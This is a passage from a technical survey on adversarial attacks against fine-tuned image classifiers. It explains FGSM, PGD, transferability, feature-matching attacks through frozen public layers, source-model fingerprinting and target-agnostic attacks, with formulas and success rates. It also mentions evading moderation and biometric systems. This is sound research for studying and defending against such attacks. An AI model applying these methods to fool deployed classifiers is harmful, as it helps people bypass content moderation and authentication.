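# The robustness of fine-tuned neural networks and defences against transfer-learning attacks

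## Fine-tuning, adversarial examples and black-box attacks

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network already trained on one task and training it further on another. Pre-training is the expensive first stage, in which a company or university trains a large network on a large, general dataset and publishes the weights, the millions of numbers that training has adjusted. Other people download those weights and adapt them to their own problem with a much smaller dataset, which saves a great deal of money and labour. However, an attacker can download the same weights and use them to attack the adapted network without seeing that network's own weights. The attacker can use the published weights to look for adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that a person would barely notice, yet enough to make the adapted network give a wrong answer.

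The public pre-trained network is the source model, which many papers call the teacher. Further training on a new task, the downstream task, produces the fine-tuned model, or student.

### How fine-tuning works

An image classifier is a stack of layers, each of which processes the output of the layer below. The first layers respond to edges and lines, later ones respond to larger patterns, and a final classification layer turns the resulting features into one score per label. The layers below the classification layer form the encoder, which maps an image to a vector of features. Encoders are worth reusing because features that distinguish a thousand kinds of object tend to help distinguish other things too.

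*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual transfer-learning procedure. A developer copies the first N − 1 of the source model's N layers, adds a new classification layer with one output per downstream class, and trains on the downstream data. The developer can freeze all the copied layers, so that their weights stay fixed, and train only the new layer, or freeze just the first K layers and train the rest. If K = 0, training updates every layer, and the copied weights serve only as a starting point.

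A small experiment in the same paper shows why fine-tuning is useful. The task was to recognise 65 people from 10 photographs each. The researchers fine-tuned VGG-Face, a 16-layer network trained on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 other people, and reached 93.47% accuracy. The same architecture trained from random weights did about as well as guessing, or roughly 1.5%.

Which regime works best depends on how far the downstream task lies from the original one, and on how much data the developer has. Wang and colleagues tried all three on four tasks, this time with 90 photographs per person for the faces:

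| Downstream task | Source model's training data | Last layer only | First K layers frozen (best K) | Every layer updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Faces | 98.55% | 98.00% (14 of 16) | 75.85% |
| Irises | ImageNet | 88.27% | 88.22% (14 of 16) | 81.72% |
| Traffic signs | ImageNet | 62.51% | 96.16% (10 of 16) | 94.39% |
| Flowers | ImageNet | 43.63% | 92.45% (10 of 50) | 95.59% |

ImageNet is a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, mostly of everyday objects and animals. Features learned from it needed considerable retraining for traffic signs and flowers. Iris recognition was an exception, because training only the last layer worked best even though iris scans are not everyday photographs. Scarce data alone can also determine how many layers to retrain. With 50 photographs per person instead of 90, the face model's accuracy fell to 19.1% when only 13 layers were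 frozen, but was still 97.69% when only the last layer was trained.

### Making an adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a different label. The search succeeded on every image they tried. These changes reduced accuracy far more than random noise did. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel took a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but 51% of the classifications were still correct.

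To compare attacks one has to say how large a change the attacker may make. That limit is the perturbation budget, written ε, and it needs a norm, a rule for measuring size. If the change to an image made of D numbers is r = (r₁, …, r_D), the two common norms are:

L2: ‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + … + r_D²)

L∞: ‖r‖∞ = the largest of |r₁|, …, |r_D|

The L2 norm measures the straight-line length of a change, and the L∞ norm measures the largest change to any single value. Shifting each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale, gives an L∞ size of 0.031 and an L2 size of about 12.2. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 has size 1 in both norms. A budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm, and neither norm matches human perception very well. Wang and colleagues measured their changes with DSSIM, an index of perceived structural difference,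 because L2 budgets of similar strength left visible tattoo-like patterns on faces.

The attacker's problem comes in two versions, which Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, set side by side. One is to find the smallest change that alters the answer. The other fixes a budget and asks which change inside it most raises the loss, the quantity that training pushes down and that grows as the network's answer gets worse. For the fixed-budget version Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a very cheap solution, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

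x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Let x be the image, y its true label and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss changes as that value increases. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

A classifier with two input features can illustrate FGSM. Its score is 2x₁ − x₂, where a positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. The input (0.5, 0.6) belongs to A, and the classifier labels it correctly, with a score of 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. With the usual logistic loss, which is ln(1 + e^(−score)) for an input of class A, the gradient with respect to the input is about (−0.80, 0.40), and its signs are (−1, +1). With ε = 0.2, FGSM moves the input to (0.3, 0.8). The new score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the classifier now classifies it as B. The score fell by ε times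 the sum of the absolute weights, 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6, which is the largest drop possible within the L∞ limit.

Images are so vulnerable because small changes to many input values add up. Changing each of n input values by ε can shift the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. This shift grows with n even when ε stays small. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%.

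For a linear classifier one step is exact. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one big step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this form:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest point inside it, which for L∞ means clipping each value to within ε of its original. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the budget. On the two-feature classifier, PGD with α = 0.05 starting from the original input reaches the same point (0.3, 0.8) after four steps and stays there. On deep networks, the extra steps make the attack stronger. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, one network that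 Mądry and colleagues had hardened kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, all at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale.

Those percentages are robust accuracy, the share of adversarial examples that the model classifies correctly. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Papers also report an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack has the intended effect. Readers need to check the denominator of this rate, because some researchers attack only images that the model already classified correctly, while others attack every image and so count the model's ordinary mistakes as successes.

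### Kinds of attacker

Computing these gradients requires the network's weights. An attack by someone who has the weights is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the weights and can at most send inputs to the network and read its outputs.

Some black-box attackers send the victim model many slightly different inputs and use its replies to adjust the attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide these query attacks into score-based ones, which use the model's numerical scores, and decision-based ones, which use only the predicted label. Other attackers use white-box methods to craft the adversarial example on a surrogate, a model they have full access to, and then submit the finished image to the victim. This preparation requires no queries to the victim. An attacker can also combine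 the two approaches by using queries to train a replica of the victim, which then serves as the surrogate.

Attacks differ in the attacker's aim as well as in their access to the model. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label and is usually harder. For example, someone might try to make a face-recognition system identify them as a specific employee. In the formulas, the targeted attacker decreases the loss for the chosen label instead of increasing the loss for the true one.

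The term "black-box" covers attackers with different amounts of knowledge. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) divides that knowledge into four parts: the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the learned weights. Someone attacking a fine-tuned model often knows the architecture and the original weights, but not the downstream data or the final weights.

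### Adversarial training and adaptive attacks

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated as training proceeds. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights and δ for the change to the input. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training then adjusts θ to lower the loss at the point PGD has found. The resulting network is less accurate on clean images, scoring 87.3% on CIFAR-10, against 95.2% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large budgets instead of PGD, the networks overfitted to FGSM's narrow set of examples and had no robustness against PGD. Results like this are why researchers ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed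 with knowledge of the defence. For instance, if a defence blurs images before classifying them, an adaptive attacker computes the gradient through the blur as well.

### Why an example made on one model fools another

Surrogate attacks rely on different networks sharing weaknesses, which Szegedy and colleagues had already observed. Adversarial examples made on one small MNIST network caused a 20.3% error rate in another with half as many units per layer, which misclassified nothing under larger random noise. Examples made on the smaller network caused an error rate of only 6.6% in the larger one.

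Adversarial examples still transfer unevenly between networks. The 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, as the surrogate and limited perturbations to 16/255 in L∞. Ten steps of iterated FGSM fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, VGG-16 (an older convolutional network) 36.5% and a vision transformer, whose architecture is quite different, 7.5%. Single-step FGSM fooled the surrogate less often (49.2%) but the other two more often (54.6% and 11.9%), perhaps because the extra steps in the iterated version fitted the examples too closely to one network. Later attacks have avoided this, and one of them, GRA, fooled VGG-16 84.6% of the time and the transformer 46.3%.

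The two-feature classifier illustrates when adversarial examples transfer. Its adversarial example moved the input from (0.5, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.8). A second classifier, with score 1.5x₁ − x₂, gives 0.15 before the move and −0.35 after it, so the same example fools it. A third, with score x₁ + x₂ − 0.9, gives the same original answer, but its score stays at 0.2 because its gradient points in an unrelated direction. Demontis and colleagues identify this alignment between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's as one of three quantities that govern transfer. The second is the size of the victim's gradients, which is how much its loss changes for a given change in input. The third is how much the surrogate's loss surface varies with its training data, because an attack on a jagged surface tends to end at a local peak that the victim's surface lacks.

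Goodfellow and colleagues thought that separately trained networks have aligned gradients because networks behave almost linearly and training on the same task leads them all to roughly the same linear classifier. They had some evidence for this, since a deep network and a simple linear one agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time when both misclassified an adversarial example. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if networks were almost linear.

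Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give better evidence for their explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network classified it as a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image as that class. The resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained only on it classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that predict the class but are brittle. Any network trained on similar data is likely to learn these patterns, and an adversarial example that manipulates them to fool one network will then also fool others that have learned them. In a further test with five architectures, those that learned more from a relabelled dataset of this kind were also easier to fool with transferred examples. Five architectures is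 a small sample, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples have other causes.

Adversarially trained models resist adversarial examples made on ordinary models, but they are themselves rather good surrogates for attacking other models. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 86.0% on PGD examples made on a normally trained copy, barely below its clean accuracy, but 64.2% on examples from an independent copy that was also adversarially trained. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which covers 36 models, adversarially trained surrogates consistently produced more transferable examples than ordinary ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports stronger transfer among robust classifiers than in any pairing that includes a non-robust one.

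### When the victim inherits its weights

The transfer described above is between models trained for the same task, usually independently. A transfer-learning attack, despite the similar name, is a black-box attack on a fine-tuned model that exploits knowledge of its source model or of the source model's training data. The situation differs because the victim started as a copy of the source model.

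*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhang, Song et al., 2020) tests adversarial examples crafted on a Model A against a Model B that is trained from scratch, fine-tuned from A, or fine-tuned from the same source model as A. The examples transferred better when fine-tuning linked the two models than when they were independent. The shared-source setup addresses a mismatch in labels. A source model trained on ImageNet's thousand classes has no labels in common with, say, a ten-class downstream task, so the attacker needs a Model A whose labels match.

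Wang and colleagues ran a strong white-box attack on the source models for their four tasks and tested the resulting images on the fine-tuned models. Fewer than 0.3% caused a misclassification. This figure may slightly understate the risk, since the attack typically looks for the smallest sufficient change, and such minimal examples transfer worse than ones the source model gets confidently wrong. The attack failed because it pushes an image across a boundary that belongs to the source model's classification layer, which is removed at the start of fine-tuning. The two models still share the layers underneath, so Wang and colleagues aimed their own attack there, altering an image until its features in the copied layers resembled those of a different image.

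## How much study fine-tuned models have received, and why so little

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with independently trained ones and remarked that "surprisingly, few research works pay attention" to the robustness of transfer learning. Four of the five authors later developed a new attack. In *Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models with Transferred Evolutionary Strategies*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022) concluded that "the robustness of fine-tuned neural networks has been less studied despite their prevalence". They hoped their attack would encourage work on transfer-learning models that are both effective and robust, and left defences for a later paper.

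According to the 2022 sentence, many people use fine-tuned models, but researchers have studied their robustness less than that of models trained from scratch on a single dataset, the kind most attack papers assume.

### How common fine-tuned models are

The best counts of fine-tuned models come from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on the site. They found about 191,000 links between a model and a fine-tuned version of it, so roughly one model in ten was a documented fine-tune. The true share is probably higher, because they could count only the links that developers had recorded. Companies may also fine-tune models for their own products without ever uploading them.

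The same family trees contain nearly 120 million pairs of models with the same immediate parent. An attacker could in principle use one model in each pair as a surrogate to attack the other, which is the shared-source setting that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2020. But standard methods require both models to have the same labels, so most of these pairs would be no use to an attacker who relies on them.

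Counting uploads gives a model nobody uses the same weight as one that thousands of people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal download logs instead. Annotators worked out how 2,875 of the most downloaded models were made. These models make up about half of all downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Models made by supervised fine-tuning accounted for 21% of downloads, and those made by continued pre-training for 16%. Another 4% were quantised copies, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory. Downloads are only a proxy for use, since a single download may end up in a student's notebook or in a large commercial service.

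Hugging Face (2026) reports that the site has grown since then, passing 2 million public models in 2025, and that its users increasingly make derivatives of existing models. Its August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's models. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, according to Fortune (2026). Derivatives can include quantised copies, so neither Qwen total is an exact count of fine-tuned models.

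Most of this growth is in language models, whereas Zhang and colleagues attacked image classifiers. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, 61% of downloads were of models that take only text as input, and 9% were of models that take only images. Models that turn images into feature vectors fell from 14.8% of downloads in 2023 to 6.6% in 2025. But fine-tuned image classifiers are still widely used and important. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data was a vision transformer fine-tuned to detect sexually explicit images. Anyone who wants to get such an image past a moderation system has a reason to attack this model.

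### How much research there is

Research attention is harder to measure, but researchers' descriptions of the field are one guide. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues wrote in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) that the robustness of models tuned from known public ones "remains largely unexplored", much as researchers had in 2020 and 2022. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since researchers have an incentive to describe their subject as neglected. The 2025 paper's survey of related work also omits the 2018 attack by Wang and colleagues and both papers by Zhang and colleagues. In the paper's setting, the attacker knows the public source model and perhaps some details of the tuning. The paper presents this setting as new, although Wang and colleagues had already attacked fine-tuned models through their source models.

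Zhang and colleagues had made a similar mistake in 2020, when they wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no one had studied how transfer learning affects robustness under black-box attacks. Wang and colleagues had published their attack at a security conference two years earlier, and the 2022 paper calls it pioneering. So the field was never quite as empty as these papers suggest. But researchers working on the same problem kept missing each other's work, a sign that the area was little studied, since a newcomer to a well-studied one would quickly come across the standard references.

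Fine-tuned models also get little attention in benchmarks. RobustBench, the best-known public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, ranks image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Some of its entries started from a network pre-trained on other data, including one that Hendrycks and colleagues built in 2019. But RobustBench's standard attacks use the network being ranked, and none starts from the pre-trained network behind it.

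This omission matters little for networks that score well on the leaderboard. An attacker who has a model's weights can find any adversarial example that an attacker without them could, so a model that truly withstands every white-box attack within a budget also withstands transferred examples within that budget. But the omission matters a great deal for ordinary fine-tuned models, which nobody has hardened. A strong white-box attack will usually bring their robust accuracy close to zero, and two models that both score zero may differ greatly in how easily an attacker can fool them using only the public source model, a difference RobustBench cannot show. Its datasets are also much larger than the ones people typically fine-tune on. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while the four downstream tasks in Zhang and colleagues' 2022 experiments had between 1,941 and 3,551.

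### Why researchers paid so little attention

Researchers have described some of the likely causes in their own papers. Other likely causes are inferences from what the work requires and how people publish models.

One documented cause is that research on robustness and research on transfer learning developed separately. Zhang and colleagues observed in 2020 that robustness studies assumed a model trained from scratch in one domain, while most transfer-learning methods aimed only at low error on ordinary new data. Neither group therefore had reason to test how fine-tuned models handle adversarial examples. Shared benchmarks probably reinforced this separation, though this is an inference. To show that a new defence beats an old one, researchers have to test both on the same dataset, which for years was usually CIFAR-10.

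A mismatch between source and downstream labels can also leave an attacker without a correct label to use in FGSM. To compute FGSM's gradient on the source model, the attacker needs a true label y from that model's own labels. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a downstream task whose classes include "batteries" and "alarm clock". ImageNet has no class for batteries, and it has three that could match an alarm clock: analog clock, digital clock and wall clock.

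This ruled out many of the existing attacks. Some of the best black-box attacks of the time used a surrogate's gradients to reduce the number of queries, and they could not run without those gradients. Pure query attacks need no surrogate, but they need many queries. Arakelyan and colleagues put the number at between 1,000 and 100,000 for each adversarial example. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues found no ready-made attack to compare with their own, so they adapted their 2020 method and borrowed another attack that had worked on ImageNet classifiers.

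Still, label mismatch explains only part of the neglect. It made the usual tools fail, but Wang and colleagues had already avoided it in 2018 by attacking the features inside the copied layers, which have no labels.

The number of possible experiments may also have discouraged researchers, although this is an inference from the size of the task. A researcher studying models trained from scratch can learn something useful from one dataset and one architecture. With fine-tuning, the result may also depend on the source model, the downstream dataset and the tuning method. Applying four tuning methods to four datasets, all from one source model, produces 16 fine-tuned models. Using each model as a surrogate to attack every other gives 16 × 15 = 240 pairs to test, and a second source model doubles the work. Arakelyan and colleagues used four methods, four datasets and 21 families of source model,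 so they had to train 352 models and make about 20,000 comparisons. Their study still covered only image classification, with source models trained by methods that date from 2016 to 2021.

The computation needed for adversarial training probably held back research on defences in particular. Training with seven steps of PGD needs seven extra gradient computations for each ordinary one, so it takes about eight times as long, which defeats much of the purpose of fine-tuning. Scarce data is a further obstacle. The smallest of the four downstream tasks in the 2022 experiments has about 30 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, where Mądry and colleagues showed that adversarial training works. The method is unlikely to work as well with so few images. This explanation is again an inference, and it cannot account for the shortage of attack papers, because an attacker does not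 have to train a robust model.

The least convincing of the proposed causes is that early results may have reassured some readers that fine-tuned models were fairly safe. As the previous section described, adversarial examples made on the source model in the usual way almost never fooled the fine-tuned models of Wang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 that fine-tuning improved robustness under white-box FGSM. But both papers also prominently presented black-box attacks that worked, so a reader would have had to ignore half of what they reported to be reassured.

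The last possible explanation is divided responsibility. The organisation that publishes a source model does not know which tasks other people will adapt it to. The developer who fine-tunes it knows the task, but may have neither the expertise nor the money to test for adversarial examples. A transfer-learning attack depends on decisions by both, and each can reasonably think the other is better placed to deal with the problem. Researchers who look to these groups for problems to work on may therefore not hear about this one.

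There is no direct evidence that this affected research, but Laufer and colleagues show how easily information disappears as models pass from one developer to another. A model card is the page on which a developer describes a model. Among models with recorded parents, the parent's card was on average about twice as long as the child's. About 30% of derivative models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Even legal conditions get lost. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, but when developers changed the licence on a Gemma derivative, they most often chose Apache-2.0 or MIT, which contain no such condition. If developers drop legally binding terms, they are unlikely to take much care to pass on a warning about adversarial examples.

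### How far the claim holds in 2026

The main objection to the 2022 claim is that researchers have studied one part of the subject since at least 2019. That year, Hendrycks and colleagues tested models that they had pre-trained and then fine-tuned adversarially, and found that the robustness gained in pre-training could carry over to a new task. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues named this work as the closest to their own. They said theirs differed because Hendrycks and colleagues had considered only white-box attacks and had used adversarial fine-tuning, while most developers use ordinary fine-tuning.

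Those distinctions are fair, but they also mean that the later wording was too broad. "The robustness of fine-tuned neural networks" includes the question that Hendrycks and colleagues studied, and by 2022 that question was not neglected. The claim of neglect is much better supported for black-box attacks that exploit a public source model. When Zhang and colleagues reviewed such attacks in 2022, they discussed two earlier papers, one of them their own. The claim is even better supported for defences against those attacks, which Zhang and colleagues had yet to develop.

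The claim about prevalence also holds only in part today. Fine-tuned models are more common than they were in 2022, but comparing 151,448 Qwen derivatives with a few papers on image classifiers does not measure neglect. Attacks on language models have their own literature, and an attacker cannot change the words of a prompt by 8/255, as they can with pixel values.

Attackers are also less likely now to have the source model's training data. The 2022 attack assumes that they can obtain it, as anyone can with ImageNet. Longpre and colleagues found that models with publicly available training data made up 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 but only about 40% in 2025. The weights remain public, so research on attackers who have the source model but not its training data has become more relevant.

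For image classifiers, the 2022 claim still holds in a narrower form. Researchers have studied white-box robustness far more than how a public source model helps an attacker, or how a developer could prevent this. The evidence is that there is no benchmark and that researchers overlook one another's work in the few existing papers, though neither is a precise measure.

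## Attacks through layers copied from a public model

Early attacks on fine-tuned models relied on developers freezing every copied layer and training only a new final one. Anyone who downloaded the same public network then had an exact copy of every layer of the developer's model except the last. In 2018 Wang and colleagues showed how an attacker could use that copy to choose which label the model gives. By 2020 two other groups had published attacks that need less information but give the attacker less control over the result.

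### Matching the features of another image

The technique came from research on single networks. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) took pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered one until its features inside a network were close to those of the other, the guide. No pixel value could change by more than 10 on the 0–255 scale. The optimisation did not use labels, but the network still gave the altered photograph the guide's label in 95 of 100 pairs, and it never gave the original label. Other networks misclassified 54% of such images on average, but usually not as the guide's class. An attacker who wants to control the label therefore needs the features of the network under attack, and a developer who freezes layers copied from a public model makes those features available to everyone.

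Wang and colleagues used a similar method on fine-tuned models. Suppose the developer froze the first K layers, and let T_K(x) be the features that layer K of the source model produces for an image x. The attacker has a source image x_s to disguise and a target image x_t from the class they want the model to output. They then search for an image x′ that solves

minimise over x′: ‖T_K(x′) − T_K(x_t)‖₂

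subject to: d(x′, x_s) < P

Wang and colleagues enforced the perturbation budget P by adding a penalty, λ · max(d − P, 0)², where d is DSSIM, the index of perceived difference. They made λ large enough that exceeding P was heavily penalised. The computation used only the source model and ran for 2,000 steps, which took about two minutes per pair of images on their graphics card.

It is easy to see why this works when the match is exact. Because the first K layers are frozen, the fine-tuned model computes S(x) = g(T_K(x)), where g stands for all the later layers. The attacker does not know g. But if T_K(x′) = T_K(x_t), then

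S(x′) = g(T_K(x′)) = g(T_K(x_t)) = S(x_t)

whatever g is. The model has to give x′ the same scores as the target image, however much the developer trained the later layers. If the model happens to misclassify the target image, x′ gets the same wrong label, so a sensible attacker chooses a clear target. The argument also requires that the later layers receive nothing except the output of layer K. Networks such as ResNet-50 have shortcuts that skip layers, but these stay inside blocks of a few layers, and the attacker can match the features at the end of a block instead.

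In practice, a small budget rules out an exact match, so the attacker has to use a close one. Suppose an encoder produces two features, (3, 1) for the target image and (1, 3) for the source image. The developer's new layer computes the score f₁ − f₂, and a positive score means the target's class. The target image scores 2 and the source image −2. If the attacker finds an image with features (2.6, 1.3), at a distance of 0.5 from the target's, that image scores 1.3 and the attack succeeds. Any features within 0.5 of the target's score at least 2 − 0.5 × √2, or about 1.29. The match can be less exact when the model classifies the target image more confidently.

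This attacker knows the source model's weights and, in the basic version, which layers the developer froze. They do not have the downstream training data or the final weights, and they query the fine-tuned model only once, with the finished image. For an untargeted attack, they try target images from several classes and keep the result with the closest match.

### Success rates on four tasks

Wang and colleagues attacked their most accurate model for each of four tasks: recognising faces, irises, traffic signs and flowers. For the targeted attack, they drew 1,000 random pairs of test images that the model classified correctly. For the untargeted attack, they drew 1,000 source images and gave the attacker five target images for each. Each success rate is the share of the 1,000 attempts that succeeded.

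| Task | Layers frozen | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The budgets were small, at 0.003 for faces and flowers and 0.005 for irises, on a scale where 0 means identical images. For traffic signs the paper gives 0.01 in one place and 0.005 in another. Wang and colleagues chose these values by looking at the altered images and confirming that they could not see the changes themselves, which is a weaker test than asking independent viewers. In an earlier poster, *Risks of Transferring Knowledge from Deep Models*, the same group reported that most of the changes to faces were in the hair and around the edges, where they are hard to notice. However, random pairing made the task harder than it would be for a real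 attacker, who could choose a more similar source image. Many pairs required a photograph of a man to pass as a particular woman, or the reverse.

The 100% untargeted rate for irises is weaker evidence of the attack's strength than it appears, because the iris model was very sensitive to noise. Randomly deleting 2% of an image's pixels lowered its accuracy from 88.27% to 51.93%. Almost any change would have fooled it, and the untargeted attack did about equally well whichever layer it used. The targeted rate of 95.9% is much better evidence, because noise alone would rarely produce one chosen label out of 1,000.

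To find out why the attack did so much worse on traffic signs and flowers, Wang and colleagues repeated it at every layer of the source models. On faces, the targeted attack worked best at layer 15, the last frozen layer. It still succeeded more than 88% of the time at layer 13, but only 1.2% of the time at layer 10 and below. To match the target's features at an early layer, an image would need nearly the same lines and edges, so it would visibly resemble the target. The features of later layers are more abstract, so a small change to the pixels can imitate them.

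Retraining some layers therefore hurts the attacker in two ways. The traffic-sign model was retrained above layer 10, so the source model's features no longer match the victim's there, and an attacker who imitates them aims at the wrong values. At layer 10 the features are still identical, but they are harder to imitate than those at layer 15. The attack's success rate on traffic signs peaked at layer 10 and fell in both directions. On flowers, where training had updated every layer, the rate was low whichever layer the attack targeted.

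The comparison between tasks does not isolate this effect, because the tasks also differ in their images and number of classes, and the flower model has a different architecture. The peak at layer 10 is more convincing evidence because it comes from a single model.

An attacker who does not know how many layers the developer froze can use the same pattern. They start at the deepest layer, try a few images, and work backwards for as long as the success rate rises, which takes some extra queries.

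### Identifying the source model

The attacker also has to know which public model the developer started from. In 2018 each machine-learning service offered its customers only a short list, so an attacker could test every candidate. Wang and colleagues devised a test for models in which the developer had trained only the last layer. The scores of such a model, before any final rescaling, are

S(x) = W · T_{N−1}(x) + b

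where W holds the weights of the new layer and b its biases, one constant per class. For each candidate, the attacker crafts an image whose features are all zero, using the same optimisation as before with a vector of zeros as the target. If the candidate is the true source model, the first term vanishes and only the biases remain, which tend to be nearly equal. If the candidate is wrong, the image produces ordinary non-zero features in the victim, and a few classes score far above the rest.

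Wang and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how even the scores were. It is 0 when every class has the same score and close to 1 when one class has nearly the whole total. They tested seven fine-tuned models, each with a different source model, and sent ten crafted images per candidate. The average coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right candidate and at least 0.443 for every wrong one. The test even distinguished two releases of Google's InceptionV3, which have the same architecture but different weights.

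This works only if the model reveals a score for every class, and many services return just a label. It also fails when the developer has retrained more than the last layer, as with the traffic-sign and flower models, where every candidate gave a coefficient above 0.839. Such a result still helps the attacker, who learns that either the source model is not on their list or the developer has retrained some of the copied layers, and can move on to an easier target.

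Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, did the same task using only labels. For each candidate public model, they took an ordinary photograph and built a second image for which the candidate computes nearly the same features. The second image did not have to resemble the photograph and often looked like abstract noise. They then sent both images to the fine-tuned model and checked whether the labels agreed. A model that contains the candidate's layers should usually give both images the same label, while any other model will probably label them differently.

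Chen and colleagues correctly identified the source of all 126 models with frozen encoders, using 100 pairs of images for each of seven candidates. Fifty pairs per candidate, or 700 queries in total, also gave perfect results. The method was less reliable when none of the candidates was the source. It wrongly named a source for 5 of 18 models built on a network outside the list, and for 5 of 36 models that had no source model. The two images in a pair can get the same label by chance, especially when there are few classes or when the model gives most strange images the same label. On one model for handwritten digits, the labels matched for 86% of a wrong candidate's pairs.

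### Models built from public tutorials

In 2018 Google, Microsoft and the makers of PyTorch, a software library that Facebook had started, all published tutorials on fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues followed them to see whether an ordinary user would end up with a vulnerable model. They identified the source model in each case and then ran the targeted attack:

| Tutorial | Source model | Downstream task | Budget | Targeted success |
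|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud ML | InceptionV3 | 5 kinds of flower | 0.001 | 96.5% |
| Microsoft CNTK | VGG-16 | 102 kinds of flower | 0.003 | 99.4% |
| PyTorch | ResNet-18 | Ants and bees | 0.001 | 88.0% |

All three models in the table have frozen encoders, but freezing the encoder was not always the default. Google's tutorial trained only the last layer, and its sample code had no setting for anything else. PyTorch's tutorial let users train either the last layer or every layer, and reported better accuracy for the last layer. Microsoft's default was to update every layer of a ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues used a frozen VGG-16 instead, so the 99.4% applies to a Microsoft user who had changed both the model and which layers were trained.

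The number of classes also affects how easily a targeted attack succeeds. If a model only classifies ants and bees, any mistake produces the attacker's target label, whereas the Microsoft attack had to produce one particular label out of 102.

The researchers had trained these models themselves. They did not attack any company's deployed system, for ethical reasons. But they pointed out that Google advertised the names of customers who used its transfer-learning service, which could help an attacker find victims. They shared the results with researchers at Google, Microsoft and Facebook before publication. Their paper also tests several defences.

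### Attacking without a target image

Someone trying to get past a voice or fingerprint lock often has no recording or print from any authorised user, so Wang and colleagues' attack has no features to imitate and is useless. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) describes an attack that needs no target image. The attacker has only the public model, with no examples from the system's classes, no class labels and no scores. The attacker also only needs the system to accept an input as any one of its authorised users.

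The attack exploits how the last layer turns features into confidence. Suppose an input makes feature i very large and every other feature zero. Ignoring biases, the score for class c is W_{c,i} times feature i, so the class with the largest weight on that feature gets the highest score. The attacker does not know which class this will be, but a larger feature always widens the gap between its score and the others. Softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities, turns even a modest gap into a probability near 1 for that class.

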